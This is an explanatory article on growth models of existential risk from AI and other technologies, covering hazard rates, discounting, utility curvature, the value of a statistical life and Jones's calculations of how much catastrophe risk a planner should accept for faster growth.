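# Delaying a risky technology until safety catches up: what growth models say when rising welfare raises the stakes

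## The decision, the argument for delay, and the terms it uses

Some technologies can greatly raise living standards but might also destroy the society that uses them. Economists study this trade-off with growth models, which are equations for how technology, output and consumption change over time. They add to these models a chance that an existential catastrophe ends the whole process. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines such a catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Nuclear war and engineered viruses are the older examples, but most of the recent models concern advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

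One argument for delay is that a richer society gains less from further consumption and loses more if it dies out, so it should be less willing to take risks. On this view, it should delay a dangerous technology until safety work has made the risk acceptable.

### Four options

In the models, the decision is made by a planner, a single imaginary decision-maker who maximises expected discounted welfare for everyone. This assumption sets aside, for now, who would enforce a decision and who would evade it. Deployment means putting a technology into wide use, rather than inventing or testing it. Safety investment means the resources used to lower the chance that the technology causes catastrophe.

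The planner can deploy the technology now, deploy it after a period of safety investment, or never deploy it. The planner can also deploy it for a time and then stop, keeping the wealth gained so far.

Many models include only some of these options. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the planner chooses only how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth, where zero means never deploying it. While the AI runs, consumption grows by, for example, 10 percent a year; after the shutdown, it stays at the level it has reached. The danger per year of use is fixed, so the planner gains nothing by deploying later. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives the planner a reason to wait by assuming that a pause lowers the annual risk of the AI once it is in use, though it also postpones the growth. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, limits the delay: a leading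 country can wait only as long as its rivals need to catch up, which the paper puts at about a year.

A model's results apply only to the options it compares. If shutting the technology down is optimal in a model without safety investment, that means giving it up is better than using it as it stands. Determining whether a safer version would be worth having in ten years requires a separate calculation.

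### The argument for delay

Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Welfare is rising, because consumption per person grows over time.
2. As it rises, survival gains value relative to consumption.
3. Safety investment can lower the risk that the technology carries.
4. Waiting is cheap: little is lost by receiving the benefits later.
5. Waiting is safe: nothing else is likely to destroy the world in the meantime.

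Therefore deployment should wait until safety catches up.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) comes close to making the first half of this argument. After reviewing the growth models, it concludes that societies will increasingly put safety ahead of growth, and that safety therefore deserves more consideration than faster growth, all else being equal. Much of the dispute over delay is about the factors that this condition leaves out.

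Each premise can fail independently, and the following sections test them in turn. The first has the strongest historical support, since Jones puts American growth at about 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. The second depends on the shape of people's preferences. The third is an empirical claim about how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan points out has not been measured. Houlden's calculations cast doubt on the fourth, since a six-month pause that slightly reduces the risk lowers welfare in most of the cases he considers. On the fifth, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that much of the literature works in settings "where stagnation is perfectly safe", although risky technologies already exist.

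Premises 1 and 2 describe a trend in which a planner fifty years from now would be choosier about the same technology than a planner today, but they do not imply that today's planner should wait. A society that is still fairly poor has a lot to gain from consumption, so the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model accepts risky technologies early on and turns to safety later. The trend can even count in favour of speed. If only a rich society will spend on safety, getting rich sooner may shorten the dangerous period, an argument that *The Returns to Science* attributes to earlier work by Aschenbrenner. The case for delay therefore also needs premises 3 to 5, with numbers to compare how fast the risk falls during the wait with how much is lost in each year of waiting.

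### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

The hazard rate, written δ, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving one year is 99 percent, and the chance of surviving two is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 percent. The chance of surviving forty years is about 67 percent, which leaves about a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. This is less than 40 percent, the sum of the yearly hazards, because each year's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened before it.

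Jones works with the continuous version of this sum. The probability of surviving T years at a constant hazard is

S(T) = e^(−δT),

and with δ = 0.01 and T = 40 it comes to e^(−0.4), again about 0.67. The 0.4 in the exponent is the cumulative risk, the hazard rate added up over time. Cumulative risk is not itself a probability and can be larger than 1. To turn it into the probability of catastrophe, one takes 1 − e^(−cumulative risk). While the numbers are small the two nearly coincide: in Gan's example a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12 and gives a probability of about 11 percent. They part company as the numbers grow. A hazard of 2 percent a year for forty years adds up to 0.8, and the probability of catastrophe is 55 percent.

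Over an unlimited future, how the hazard changes matters more than its level today. Any constant hazard, however small, eventually makes catastrophe certain, because the cumulative risk grows without limit. At one in a thousand a year, the chance of surviving 5,000 years is under 1 percent. If the hazard instead starts ten times higher, at 1 percent a year, but shrinks by 2 percent of itself each year, the cumulative risk never exceeds 0.5 and the chance of surviving forever is about 61 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner build their analysis on the fact that long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite, which requires a world that keeps getting safer. They leave natural dangers aside, citing an estimate that the risk of human extinction from these is below one in 870,000 a year.

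The argument for delay also uses two other quantities. Deployment risk is the one-time probability that deploying the technology causes catastrophe. Background hazard is the hazard rate from all other sources, which continues during the delay. Some authors also distinguish state risk, which accrues for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes with the step to a new level.

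### Discounting

Planners in these models give less weight to welfare the further in the future it is. With a discount rate ρ, a unit of welfare t years from now counts as e^(−ρt) units today. Welfare a century away therefore counts for about 5 percent as much as welfare today if the rate is 3 percent a year, and 37 percent as much if the rate is 1 percent. Houlden puts the rates used by the American and British governments at roughly 2 to 4 percent, and suggests less than 1 percent for longtermists, who think decisions now should give great weight to effects on the far future.

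A constant flow of welfare u that lasts for ever is worth u/ρ today, where ρ is the discount rate. The whole future is worth twenty years of present welfare at a rate of 5 percent, and a hundred years at 1 percent. A lower discount rate therefore increases the loss from a catastrophe. It also reduces the loss from waiting. Postponing a permanent, constant benefit by ten years reduces its value by 26 percent at a rate of 3 percent, and by under 10 percent at 1 percent. Both effects favour delay, so a good part of the disagreement about delay is disagreement about the discount rate.

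A constant hazard reduces the weight on future welfare in the same way as impatience. Someone who expects a 1 percent chance of catastrophe every year and cannot change it should weight the future as if ρ were one percentage point higher. Houlden notes that ρ can be read partly as existential risk from sources other than AI. In Jones's simple model, by contrast, ρ does not affect the decision. All the growth and danger arrive at once and their consequences last forever, so discounting scales gains and losses equally.

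### Utility and curvature

Consumption has to become welfare somehow, and nearly all of these models use the same formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption per person, and γ (gamma), the curvature, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, one more dollar is worth half as much as before if gamma is 1, a quarter as much if gamma is 2, and an eighth as much if gamma is 3.

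The formula includes the constant ū because the models set the utility of being dead at zero. When gamma is above 1, the second term is negative (for gamma = 2 it is −1/c), so without a positive constant every life would rank below death. In most of economics such a constant changes nothing, because a choice between two baskets of goods depends only on the difference in their utilities. It does affect a choice between living and dying, because it raises the utility of being alive while the utility of death stays at zero.

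The second term also puts an upper bound on utility. As consumption grows, −1/c approaches zero, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. Utility has no upper bound if it is logarithmic or if gamma is below 1. Jones sets today's American consumption at 1 and chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption (this ratio is the relative value of life). Utility then changes as follows.

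| Consumption | gamma = 1 | gamma = 2 | gamma = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Twice today's | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| Ten times today's | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.495 |
| Without limit | no bound | 7.00 | 6.50 |

At gamma = 2, unlimited wealth would make present American life one sixth better, and doubling income would provide half of that gain. Suppose a planner can accept a one-time risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption forever, and that consumption would otherwise stay at today's level. The planner accepts a risk of up to 1 in 7 if gamma is 2, up to 1 in 13 if gamma is 3, and any risk short of certainty if gamma is 1.

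A great deal therefore depends on gamma, which economists estimate from how people save, work and insure themselves within a narrow range of incomes. Many settle on values above 1, but nobody has observed the choices of people a hundred times richer than today's Americans, so the ceiling in the table is an extrapolation. It also assumes that new technology only increases consumption. Jones shows that the result changes if AI also lengthens lives.

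*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) combines growth, discounting and curvature. With a discount rate of 3 percent, growth of 30 percent a year under AI and a gamma of 1.5, its planner accepts certain extinction at a known future date only if that date is at least 196 years away. At 3 percent, everything after year 196 makes up only about 0.3 percent of the discounted value of a constant flow of welfare, so this extreme result probably depends as much on the level of welfare the model assigns to being alive as on curvature.

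### Where the models come from

Models of catastrophes whose likelihood depends on the planner's own choices go back at least to *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976). It considers goods such as nuclear energy, whose waste is nearly harmless up to an unknown threshold, beyond which society's consumption, and therefore utility, falls to zero. Society can recover in this pollution model by cleaning up, but the loss is permanent in a second model, where society runs out of a resource that has no substitute. *Is Sustainable Growth Optimal?* (Baranzini and Bourguignon, 1995) models human extinction and finds conditions under which the best plan keeps survival certain at the expense of growth. These depend on how developed the economy is at the start and on how utility responds to consumption. *Are There Limits to Growth?* (Stokey, 1998) considers pollution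 that is harmful but not catastrophic, and derives a path on which it first rises with income and then falls as regulation tightens. The link to the value of life came from health economics. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) explains why health's share of American spending rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000: extra consumption within a year loses its value quickly, while extra years of life do not. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2010, a draft of the paper published in 2016) applies this reasoning to technologies that can kill, and describes growth as a game of Russian roulette that a rich enough society may want to stop playing. Aschenbrenner extended that framework to existential risk in 2020. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024, first a 2023 working paper) applies the same preferences to AI to study how much risk to accept, and *How Much Should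 We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers how much to spend on lowering that risk.

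## Why survival becomes worth more relative to consumption as income rises

Economists compare survival with consumption in money terms, using what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million and save one life on average. That sum is the value of a statistical life, or VSL. It measures how people trade money against small risks, and few of them could pay that much to escape certain death.

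Jones starts from a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which makes each year worth $250,000. That is roughly six times annual consumption per person, which is about $40,000, and this is the ratio used in the previous section. On these figures, a person would give up 0.6 percent of a year's consumption, or $240, to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a year of life.

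### The formula and what doubling does to it

A year of life gives utility u(c), and one more dollar of consumption gives u′(c). Dividing the first by the second gives the value of the year in dollars. Dividing again by consumption gives the relative value of life:

v(c) = u(c) / (c·u′(c)).

With the utility function of the previous section, u′(c) is c^(−γ), and the expression becomes

v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1), or v(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

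With today's consumption set to 1 and v set to 6, the constant ū is 6 with log utility, 7 with a gamma of 2 and 6.5 with a gamma of 3. These constants give all three versions the same v today, but v differs between them once consumption doubles.

| Change when consumption doubles | gamma = 1 | gamma = 2 | gamma = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of a year, u(c) | 6 to 6.69 | 6 to 6.50 | 6 to 6.38 |
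| Utility cost of a proportional sacrifice, c·u′(c) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 0.50 | 1 to 0.25 |
| Relative value of life, v | 6 to 6.69 | 6 to 13 | 6 to 25.5 |
| Payment to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing the year | $240 to $530 | $240 to $1,030 | $240 to $1,970 |

With log utility, giving up 1 percent of consumption hurts a rich person exactly as much as a poor one, so v can rise only because life itself has become better. Doubling consumption improves life by about 12 percent. With a gamma of 3, doubling consumption improves life by only about 6 percent, but a 1 percent sacrifice then reduces welfare by only a quarter as much as before. This smaller welfare loss accounts for nearly all of the rise in v to 25.5. "The stakes rise" is therefore a slightly misleading summary of the high-curvature case, because the society has barely more to lose, while giving up consumption for safety reduces its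 welfare much less than before.

If the value of survival relative to consumption, v, is 6 today, then at ten times today's consumption it is 8.3 with log utility, 69 with a gamma of 2 and about 650 with a gamma of 3. In Jones's model of AI, the speed of this rise determines how long the planner keeps running a dangerous system. From a starting value of 6, v rises with consumption only if gamma is above five sixths. If gamma is 0.5, v falls to 4.8 when consumption doubles and keeps falling towards 2 as consumption grows further.

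Applying the formula to incomes below today's American level tests how far it can be trusted. Jones observes that people in the poorest countries should be more willing to gamble with their lives for higher living standards, and v does drop to 2.5 at half of American consumption if gamma is 2. At still lower consumption, however, utility itself becomes negative, so that death would be preferable to life. This happens at one seventh of American consumption, about $5,700 a year, if gamma is 2, and at about $11,000 if gamma is 3. Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, so the formula implies that people there would be better off dead, which is absurd. In the 2010 draft of *Life and Growth*, Jones notes that such a threshold exists but treats it as too low to matter, although with a v of 6 it is not low. Because the formula fails at low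 incomes, it deserves little confidence at seven times present income, where arguments about a rich future use it.

### What people pay for their own safety

The premise can be tested by measuring the income elasticity of the VSL, which is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is above 1, people spend a growing fraction of their income to remove a given risk, and v rises; if it is below 1, v falls.

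The model gives a definite prediction. The dollar value of a life-year is u/u′. When consumption rises by 1 percent, u rises by 1/v percent and u′ falls by gamma percent, so

elasticity = γ + 1/v.

When v is 6, this is about 1.2 with log utility, 2.2 with a gamma of 2 and 3.2 with a gamma of 3, if consumption grows in proportion to income and life expectancy stays the same.

Most estimates are lower. Hammitt and Robinson (2011) report in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* that American regulators typically assume 0.4 to 0.6 for changes in real income over time. They find substantial research behind that range, but warn that it gives nonsensical answers for much poorer populations. A quick calculation shows that an elasticity of 0.5 would imply a VSL of $1.4 million in a country with one fiftieth of American consumption, or $800 per person a year. People there would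 pay $1,400 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, which is more than they consume in a year. So the elasticity has to be higher over some part of the income range between poor and rich.

Surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety fit this pattern. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) pools such surveys from many countries and finds an average elasticity of 0.94 to 1.05, or 0.65 to 0.80 after controlling for other differences. The elasticity is about 1.0 in lower-income countries and about 0.55 in affluent ones. Estimates based on the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs are similar, at about 0.5 in the United States and 1.1 elsewhere, after correcting for the tendency of low estimates to go unpublished.

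Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn (2004) obtained much higher figures, 1.5 to 1.7, by following American wages from 1940 to 1980 instead of comparing richer and poorer people at one time. Their approach suits the argument for delay better, because that argument concerns a whole society growing richer. Hall and Jones cite Costa and Kahn, along with work by Hammitt and two co-authors, as signs that the value of life grows about twice as fast as income.

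The longer record gives less support to the idea that survival becomes worth more relative to consumption. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, join Costa and Kahn's estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) to the $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation now uses. After inflation, the VSL grew by 2.2 percent a year between 1940 and 2024, close to the growth rate of consumption. Most of that growth came before 1980, and the VSL has grown by only 0.4 percent a year since. Part of the slowdown may be an artefact, because the series switches in 1980 from Costa and Kahn's wage-based estimates to an official figure. Even so, anyone who relies on the earlier growth has to explain why it slowed.

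The table translates these estimates into the terms of the model. The last column assumes that the elasticity stays constant while income doubles.

| Evidence | Elasticity | Gamma implied at v = 6 | v after income doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| American regulators' assumption (Hammitt and Robinson) | 0.4–0.6 | 0.2–0.4 | 4.0–4.5 |
| Surveys, affluent countries (Masterman and Viscusi) | 0.55 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
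| Surveys, all countries (Masterman and Viscusi) | 0.94–1.05 | 0.8–0.9 | 5.8–6.2 |
| Range across meta-analyses (Trammell and Jones) | 0.7–1.5 | 0.5–1.3 | 4.9–8.5 |
| American wages, 1940–1980 (Costa and Kahn) | 1.5–1.7 | 1.3–1.5 | 8.5–9.7 |

None of these is close to the 13 that a gamma of 2 predicts. Since 1/v is positive, the elasticity must exceed gamma. But economists who study saving and investment often put gamma at about 2, while many who study the VSL report elasticities below 1, and in the standard model the two groups cannot both be right. Louis Kaplow pointed out this conflict in 2005.

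If the VSL studies are right and the model is sound, gamma is probably below 1, utility has no ceiling, and a planner should accept large risks for a big enough gain in consumption. If gamma really is 2, people's choices about their own safety differ greatly from what the model predicts. The dispute over gamma doesn't affect today's v of about 6, which comes from the VSL itself. A planner with a constant v would still care a great deal about survival, but growing wealth would give no reason to be more cautious in fifty years than now.

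### How v could stay constant

If the value of life had an income elasticity of 1, v, the value of survival relative to consumption, would stay at its present level however rich people became. Much of the international evidence points to an elasticity near 1, and a model can produce that elasticity even when utility is strongly curved.

Gamma determines how quickly extra consumption loses value within a year, how willing people are to shift consumption between years, and how much they dislike risk. Boarini, Ripoll and colleagues (2016) note in *Beyond GDP* that the standard formula has no separate parameter for aversion to risks to life. Juan Córdoba and Marla Ripoll (2017) add one, using preferences from financial economics that separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. In the simplest version, lifetime welfare equals consumption multiplied by a factor that depends only on the chances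 of survival. If removing some danger raises that factor by 0.6 percent, people will give up 0.6 percent of their consumption for it, whether that means $240 out of $40,000 or $2,400 out of $400,000. However quickly extra consumption loses value within a year, v does not rise with income, because this version lacks the constant ū that drove the rise.

The drawback of this solution is that a planner with such preferences no longer maximises expected discounted welfare, the starting point of nearly all growth models of existential risk. The result also depends on the simplest version. If life is worth living only above some fixed subsistence level of consumption, v rises with income again, though the rise levels off as subsistence becomes a small part of consumption.

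Trammell and Jones raise a different doubt, about whether a fixed utility function can describe growth at all. They give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods then on sale would have done little for him. In their illustration, each good can provide only so much utility, and long-run progress comes mainly from new and better goods.

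Suppose that all goods are alike, and that spending and the number of goods both double. People spend as much on each good as before, so total utility doubles, while an extra dollar adds the same utility as it did before. A year of life is therefore worth twice as many dollars, but consumption has also doubled, so v stays the same. On this account, v rises when people buy more of the goods they already have, but not when growth consists of new goods. Historical growth has clearly been a mixture of the two.

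Trammell and Jones also estimate how much welfare has grown. They multiply the VSL by the utility of an extra dollar, using interest rates to infer how fast that utility has changed. In their baseline, American lifetime utility has risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling under a stable utility function. They suggest that new goods have raised the ceiling on utility. If so, a new technology could lift utility above the ceiling of 7 in Jones's calibration, and the planner who rejects infinite consumption to avoid a small risk is giving up more than that calibration implies. However, the estimate is very sensitive to the interest rate. With a rate 4 percentage points above that on Treasury bills, Trammell and Jones calculate that lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half over the same period.

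### The rising share of health spending

The better evidence for a rising v comes from what whole countries spend on staying alive. In the simple version of Hall and Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and health care, and health care lengthens their lives. Lifetime utility is the number of years lived multiplied by the utility of each year. The best division satisfies

health spending / consumption = ε·v,

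where ε is the percentage by which 1 percent more health spending lengthens life. With a v of 6, the American health share of 15.4 percent in 2000 is optimal if ε is about 0.03. Were ε to stay at 0.03 while consumption doubled, the best share would rise to 17 percent with log utility, 28 percent with a gamma of 2 and 44 percent with a gamma of 3.

In reality ε tends to fall, because medicine runs into diminishing returns. Hall and Jones therefore treat the health share as depending on whether returns diminish faster for medicine or for consumption. For their full model, they estimate the returns to medicine from American spending and death rates by age between 1950 and 2000, measuring health as the inverse of the death rate, excluding accidents and homicides. Among the very young and the middle-aged, 1 percent more spending improves this measure by 0.25 to 0.40 percent, compared with only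 0.04 percent in the oldest group. The data cannot separate the effect of medicine from those of better education, cleaner air and less smoking, so Hall and Jones assume that technology and extra spending account for two thirds of the fall in mortality.

To calculate v, they use a gamma of 2, taken from research on saving, asset prices and labour supply, and a VSL of $3 million, near the bottom of the range published at the time. Most of their simulations put the best health share above 30 percent by 2050, with a full range of 23 to 45 percent. A higher VSL shifts the whole path upwards. At $5 million, the best share was already 28 percent in 2000, almost double the actual US share. Gamma controls the slope. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best share slowly declines because medicine's diminishing returns outweigh the rise in v. A rising v therefore justifies a rising share of spending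 on safety only if the money keeps buying protection, and nobody has fifty years of data on whether it does for existential risk.

Many health economists attribute the historical rise in the health share to the invention of expensive treatments rather than to rising income. Hall and Jones answer that nobody has to use a treatment merely because it exists, and that the health share has risen in countries with very different ways of paying for care. A research summary in the NBER Reporter (2013) makes the same point for every OECD country with data. Within the United States, however, individuals' health spending rises much less than in proportion to their income, while the theory predicts a more than proportional rise. Hall and Jones reply that insurance limits what individuals can choose, which is plausible but makes the prediction hard to test. If income drove the national trend, near-log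 utility describes people's preferences poorly, but if insurance and new treatments drove it, the trend is weak evidence about gamma.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, also points to three other trends that fit: medicine's growing share of research, the sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental regulations, and the growth of research on alternative energy. Clancy calls this evidence correlational, and each trend has other possible causes. Together with the health share, these trends make it hard to believe that v has been falling, as an elasticity of 0.5 would imply, but they do not show that it has been doubling with every doubling of income.

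### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The argument so far concerns death, but a catastrophe might instead leave people alive and poorer. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) study how much a society should pay to avert catastrophes that cut consumption by a fixed proportion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the wealth effect disappears in that setting.

The reason is visible in the algebra. Suppose that consumption will be cut by half with a probability of 1 percent, and that gamma is 2. The society will give up a fraction w of its consumption to remove the risk, where

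1/(1 − w) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2,

so w is about 1 percent. Neither the level of consumption nor the constant ū appears in the equation. A society a hundred times richer would give up the same 1 percent.

Extinction differs because the outcome is the same however much people consumed before. With a gamma of 2, dying is as bad as a fall to one seventh of today's American consumption. The wealth effect is entirely the growth of this equivalent cut as consumption rises, from 86 percent at today's level to 93 percent at twice that level and almost 99 percent at ten times.

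The argument therefore depends on whether the worst outcome improves as society gets richer. A collapse into permanent subsistence farming would leave survivors at roughly the same level whether it happened in 2030 or 2130, so in this respect it resembles extinction. By contrast, a war or pandemic that destroyed half the economy, however large it had grown, would leave a richer society better off than a poorer one, and rising income gives a planner no reason to sacrifice a larger share of consumption to prevent it.

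## Using a risky technology when its danger cannot be reduced

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones uses the relative value of life, v, to calculate how much danger fast growth is worth. The planner faces an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone, and no research can make it safer. In the first of Jones's two models, the planner can switch the AI off again. In the second, the planner must either deploy it permanently or never use it. The figures here come from the November 2023 working paper.

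### How long to run the AI

The AI makes consumption grow at rate g and carries a hazard rate of δ until the planner switches it off after T years. Because Jones lets all the growth and danger arrive at once, expected welfare is

W(T) = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT)),

where N is the number of people, ρ the discount rate and c₀ today's consumption. Running the AI slightly longer lowers the chance of survival at the proportional rate δ. It raises utility at the proportional rate g·c·u′(c)/u(c), which is g/v. The planner therefore keeps going as long as g/v is greater than δ, and stops when

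v(c) = g/δ.

The size of the population drops out, as the discount rate does.

In his main case, Jones assumes growth of 10 percent a year and a hazard of 1 percent a year, so g/δ is 10. Since v is about 6 today, the planner runs the AI until v reaches 10. With log utility, v is 6 + log c, so log c must reach 4, which means consumption must grow about 55-fold. With a gamma of 2, v is 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a rise of about 57 percent. With a gamma of 3, v is 6.5c² − 0.5, and consumption needs to rise by only about 27 percent.

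| Gamma | Consumption at shutdown (today = 1) | Years of use | Probability of catastrophe | Gain in expected welfare over never starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 0.7% |

The consumption levels, years and probabilities match Jones's table, which rounds the two smaller risks to 4 and 2 percent. The welfare gains follow from the same formula. With a gamma of 2 or 3, these gains are so small that a planner who never switched the AI on would lose very little.

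If the hazard is 2 percent a year, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever gamma is. The hazard would have to be below 1.67 percent for the planner to use it. Jones calls his two hazard rates "completely made up", yet with log utility the planner uses the AI for forty years at the lower rate and never at the higher one. His assumed growth rate is also generous, at five times the American average. Faster growth doesn't help if the hazard rises in proportion. An AI that gave 30 percent growth at a 3 percent hazard would leave the planner with the same final consumption and total risk as one that gave 10 percent growth at a 1 percent hazard, but in a third of the time. Jones thinks growth and danger probably do rise together, since an AI able to transform the economy is also the kind most likely to be dangerous.

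Under this rule, making the AI safer can raise the total risk of extinction that the planner accepts, because the planner uses it for longer. With log utility, the hazard added up over the years of use is δT = 1 − 6δ/g, so the accepted probability of extinction is 1 − e^(−(1 − 6δ/g)), which rises as the hazard falls. If the hazard is halved to 0.5 percent a year, the planner runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a 50 percent chance of extinction instead of 33 percent. As the hazard approaches zero, the accepted probability approaches 63 percent. With a gamma of 2, the effect is weaker and eventually reverses, with an accepted risk of 5.3 percent at a hazard of 0.5 percent a year and 2.6 percent at 0.1 percent.

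These results assume that v rises with income, but much of the evidence on what people pay for their own safety casts doubt on that. If v stayed at 6 however rich people became, the planner would never stop using an AI after starting it. The planner would use an AI with a hazard of 1 percent until it killed everyone, but would never start using one with a hazard of 2 percent.

Where v does rise, the rule is to stop the AI at a fixed level of consumption, so poorer societies run it for longer. With a gamma of 2 and a hazard of 1 percent, a planner starting from half of American consumption would run it for 11.5 years and accept an 11 percent risk. This calculation assumes a single planner with a single gamma, so it leaves out conflicts between people who tolerate different levels of risk. Jones points out in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from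 the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), that the entrepreneurs who design these systems may tolerate more risk than the average person. *The Economics of p(doom)* makes a similar point about political leaders and the heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk.

### If the economy also grows without AI

The first model has no growth once the AI is off, so its planner must choose between dangerous growth and permanent stagnation. This overstates the case for using the AI. Houlden lets consumption grow at 2 percent a year after the shutdown and spreads the danger over the years of use. With a gamma of 1.01, AI growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. With a gamma of 2 or 3, the planner no longer uses the AI at all. If AI growth is 30 percent, the change is modest, because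 growth of 2 percent a year afterwards is small compared with that.

The reason is easiest to see with log utility, where the stopping rule becomes

6 + log c + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ,

with g₀ for growth without AI. Ordinary growth enters twice. On the right, the AI gets credit only for the extra 8 points of growth. On the left, extinction now destroys a future that would have been richer than the present, so the planner has more to lose.

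The discount rate now matters as well. The planner runs the AI for 16 years at a discount rate of 5 percent, for 13 years at 3 percent, and not at all at 1 percent. Accepting the one-in-three gamble therefore depends on both log utility and the assumption that there is no other source of growth. Without that second assumption, the accepted risk falls to about one in eight at a discount rate of 3 percent.

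### Deploying for good or not at all

An AI that has taken control of the economy may be impossible to switch off, so Jones's second model removes that option. The planner faces a deployment risk, p, only once, at the start. The alternative to deploying the AI is ordinary growth of 2 percent.

Welfare is the discounted sum of everyone's utility. Births add people and deaths remove them, so the effective discount rate r is the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the mortality rate. Jones sets r at 2 percent, of which mortality makes up 1 percent, equivalent to a life expectancy of 100 years. With a gamma of 2 and today's consumption and population set to 1, welfare under steady growth g is

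U = 7/r − 1/(r + g).

Without AI, this is 350 − 25 = 325. With growth of 10 percent, it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The planner deploys if (1 − p) × 341.7 is more than 325, which is true when p is below the cutoff risk of 4.9 percent.

Jones computes it for two growth cases and two mortality rates. In the more extreme growth case, the AI brings an immediate singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite.

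| Gamma | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In a 2025 presentation, Jones put the cutoff at 2 percent or less for a gamma of 2 or 3. That fits the working paper's figure for a gamma of 3 but not for 2.

With a gamma of 2, the acceptable risk is barely two percentage points higher for infinite wealth than for 10 percent growth, because utility has a ceiling and fast growth soon gets close to it. The 7.1 percent is half the 1-in-7 risk the same planner would accept if consumption otherwise stayed at today's level forever, and ordinary growth accounts for the difference. With a gamma of 1 or less, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing and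 takes it as a reason to prefer values above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise finds that a planner may refuse transformative AI when its risk cannot be brought to zero, and that only unbounded utility overturns this result.

### Why longer lives count for so much

Halving mortality raises the cutoff for acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. With a gamma of 2, an AI that halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent would justify a risk of 25.8 percent. Also raising growth to 10 percent would add only three percentage points.

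Under the same ceiling, extra consumption can raise the utility of a year from 6 to 7 at most, while an extra year of life adds the full 6 or 7. Lives saved and lives lost to extinction are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units". Notes on his 2023 lecture at Markus' Academy, a Princeton series, describe the trade as "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption". If people die of ordinary causes at rate m and the extinction hazard is δ, a person's chance of living another T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two rates. An AI that cut ordinary mortality by half a percentage point could therefore add half a point of extinction hazard without changing anyone's life expectancy.

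The same offset works in the first model. Houlden shows that if running the AI also makes the population grow at rate n, the planner can subtract n from the hazard δ. With n at 0.5 percent and δ at 1 percent, the effective hazard is 0.5 percent, and a planner with a gamma of 2 runs the AI for 11 years instead of 4.5. If n is as large as δ, the planner never turns the AI off.

Lower mortality raises the cutoff more when the discount rate is lower. If a singularity only raises consumption, lowering r from 2 percent to 0.55 percent reduces Jones's cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with a gamma of 2, because a planner who cares more about the distant future takes fewer risks with it. But if the AI also halves mortality, the same change in r raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent. At the lower rate, taking half a point off mortality brings r from 0.55 percent down to 0.05 percent, which makes the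 future worth about eleven times as much.

That number is suspect because of how the model treats population. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. He addresses this with a second example in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan then doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. The result holds in a weaker form, but it still depends on counting a larger population as proportionally better.

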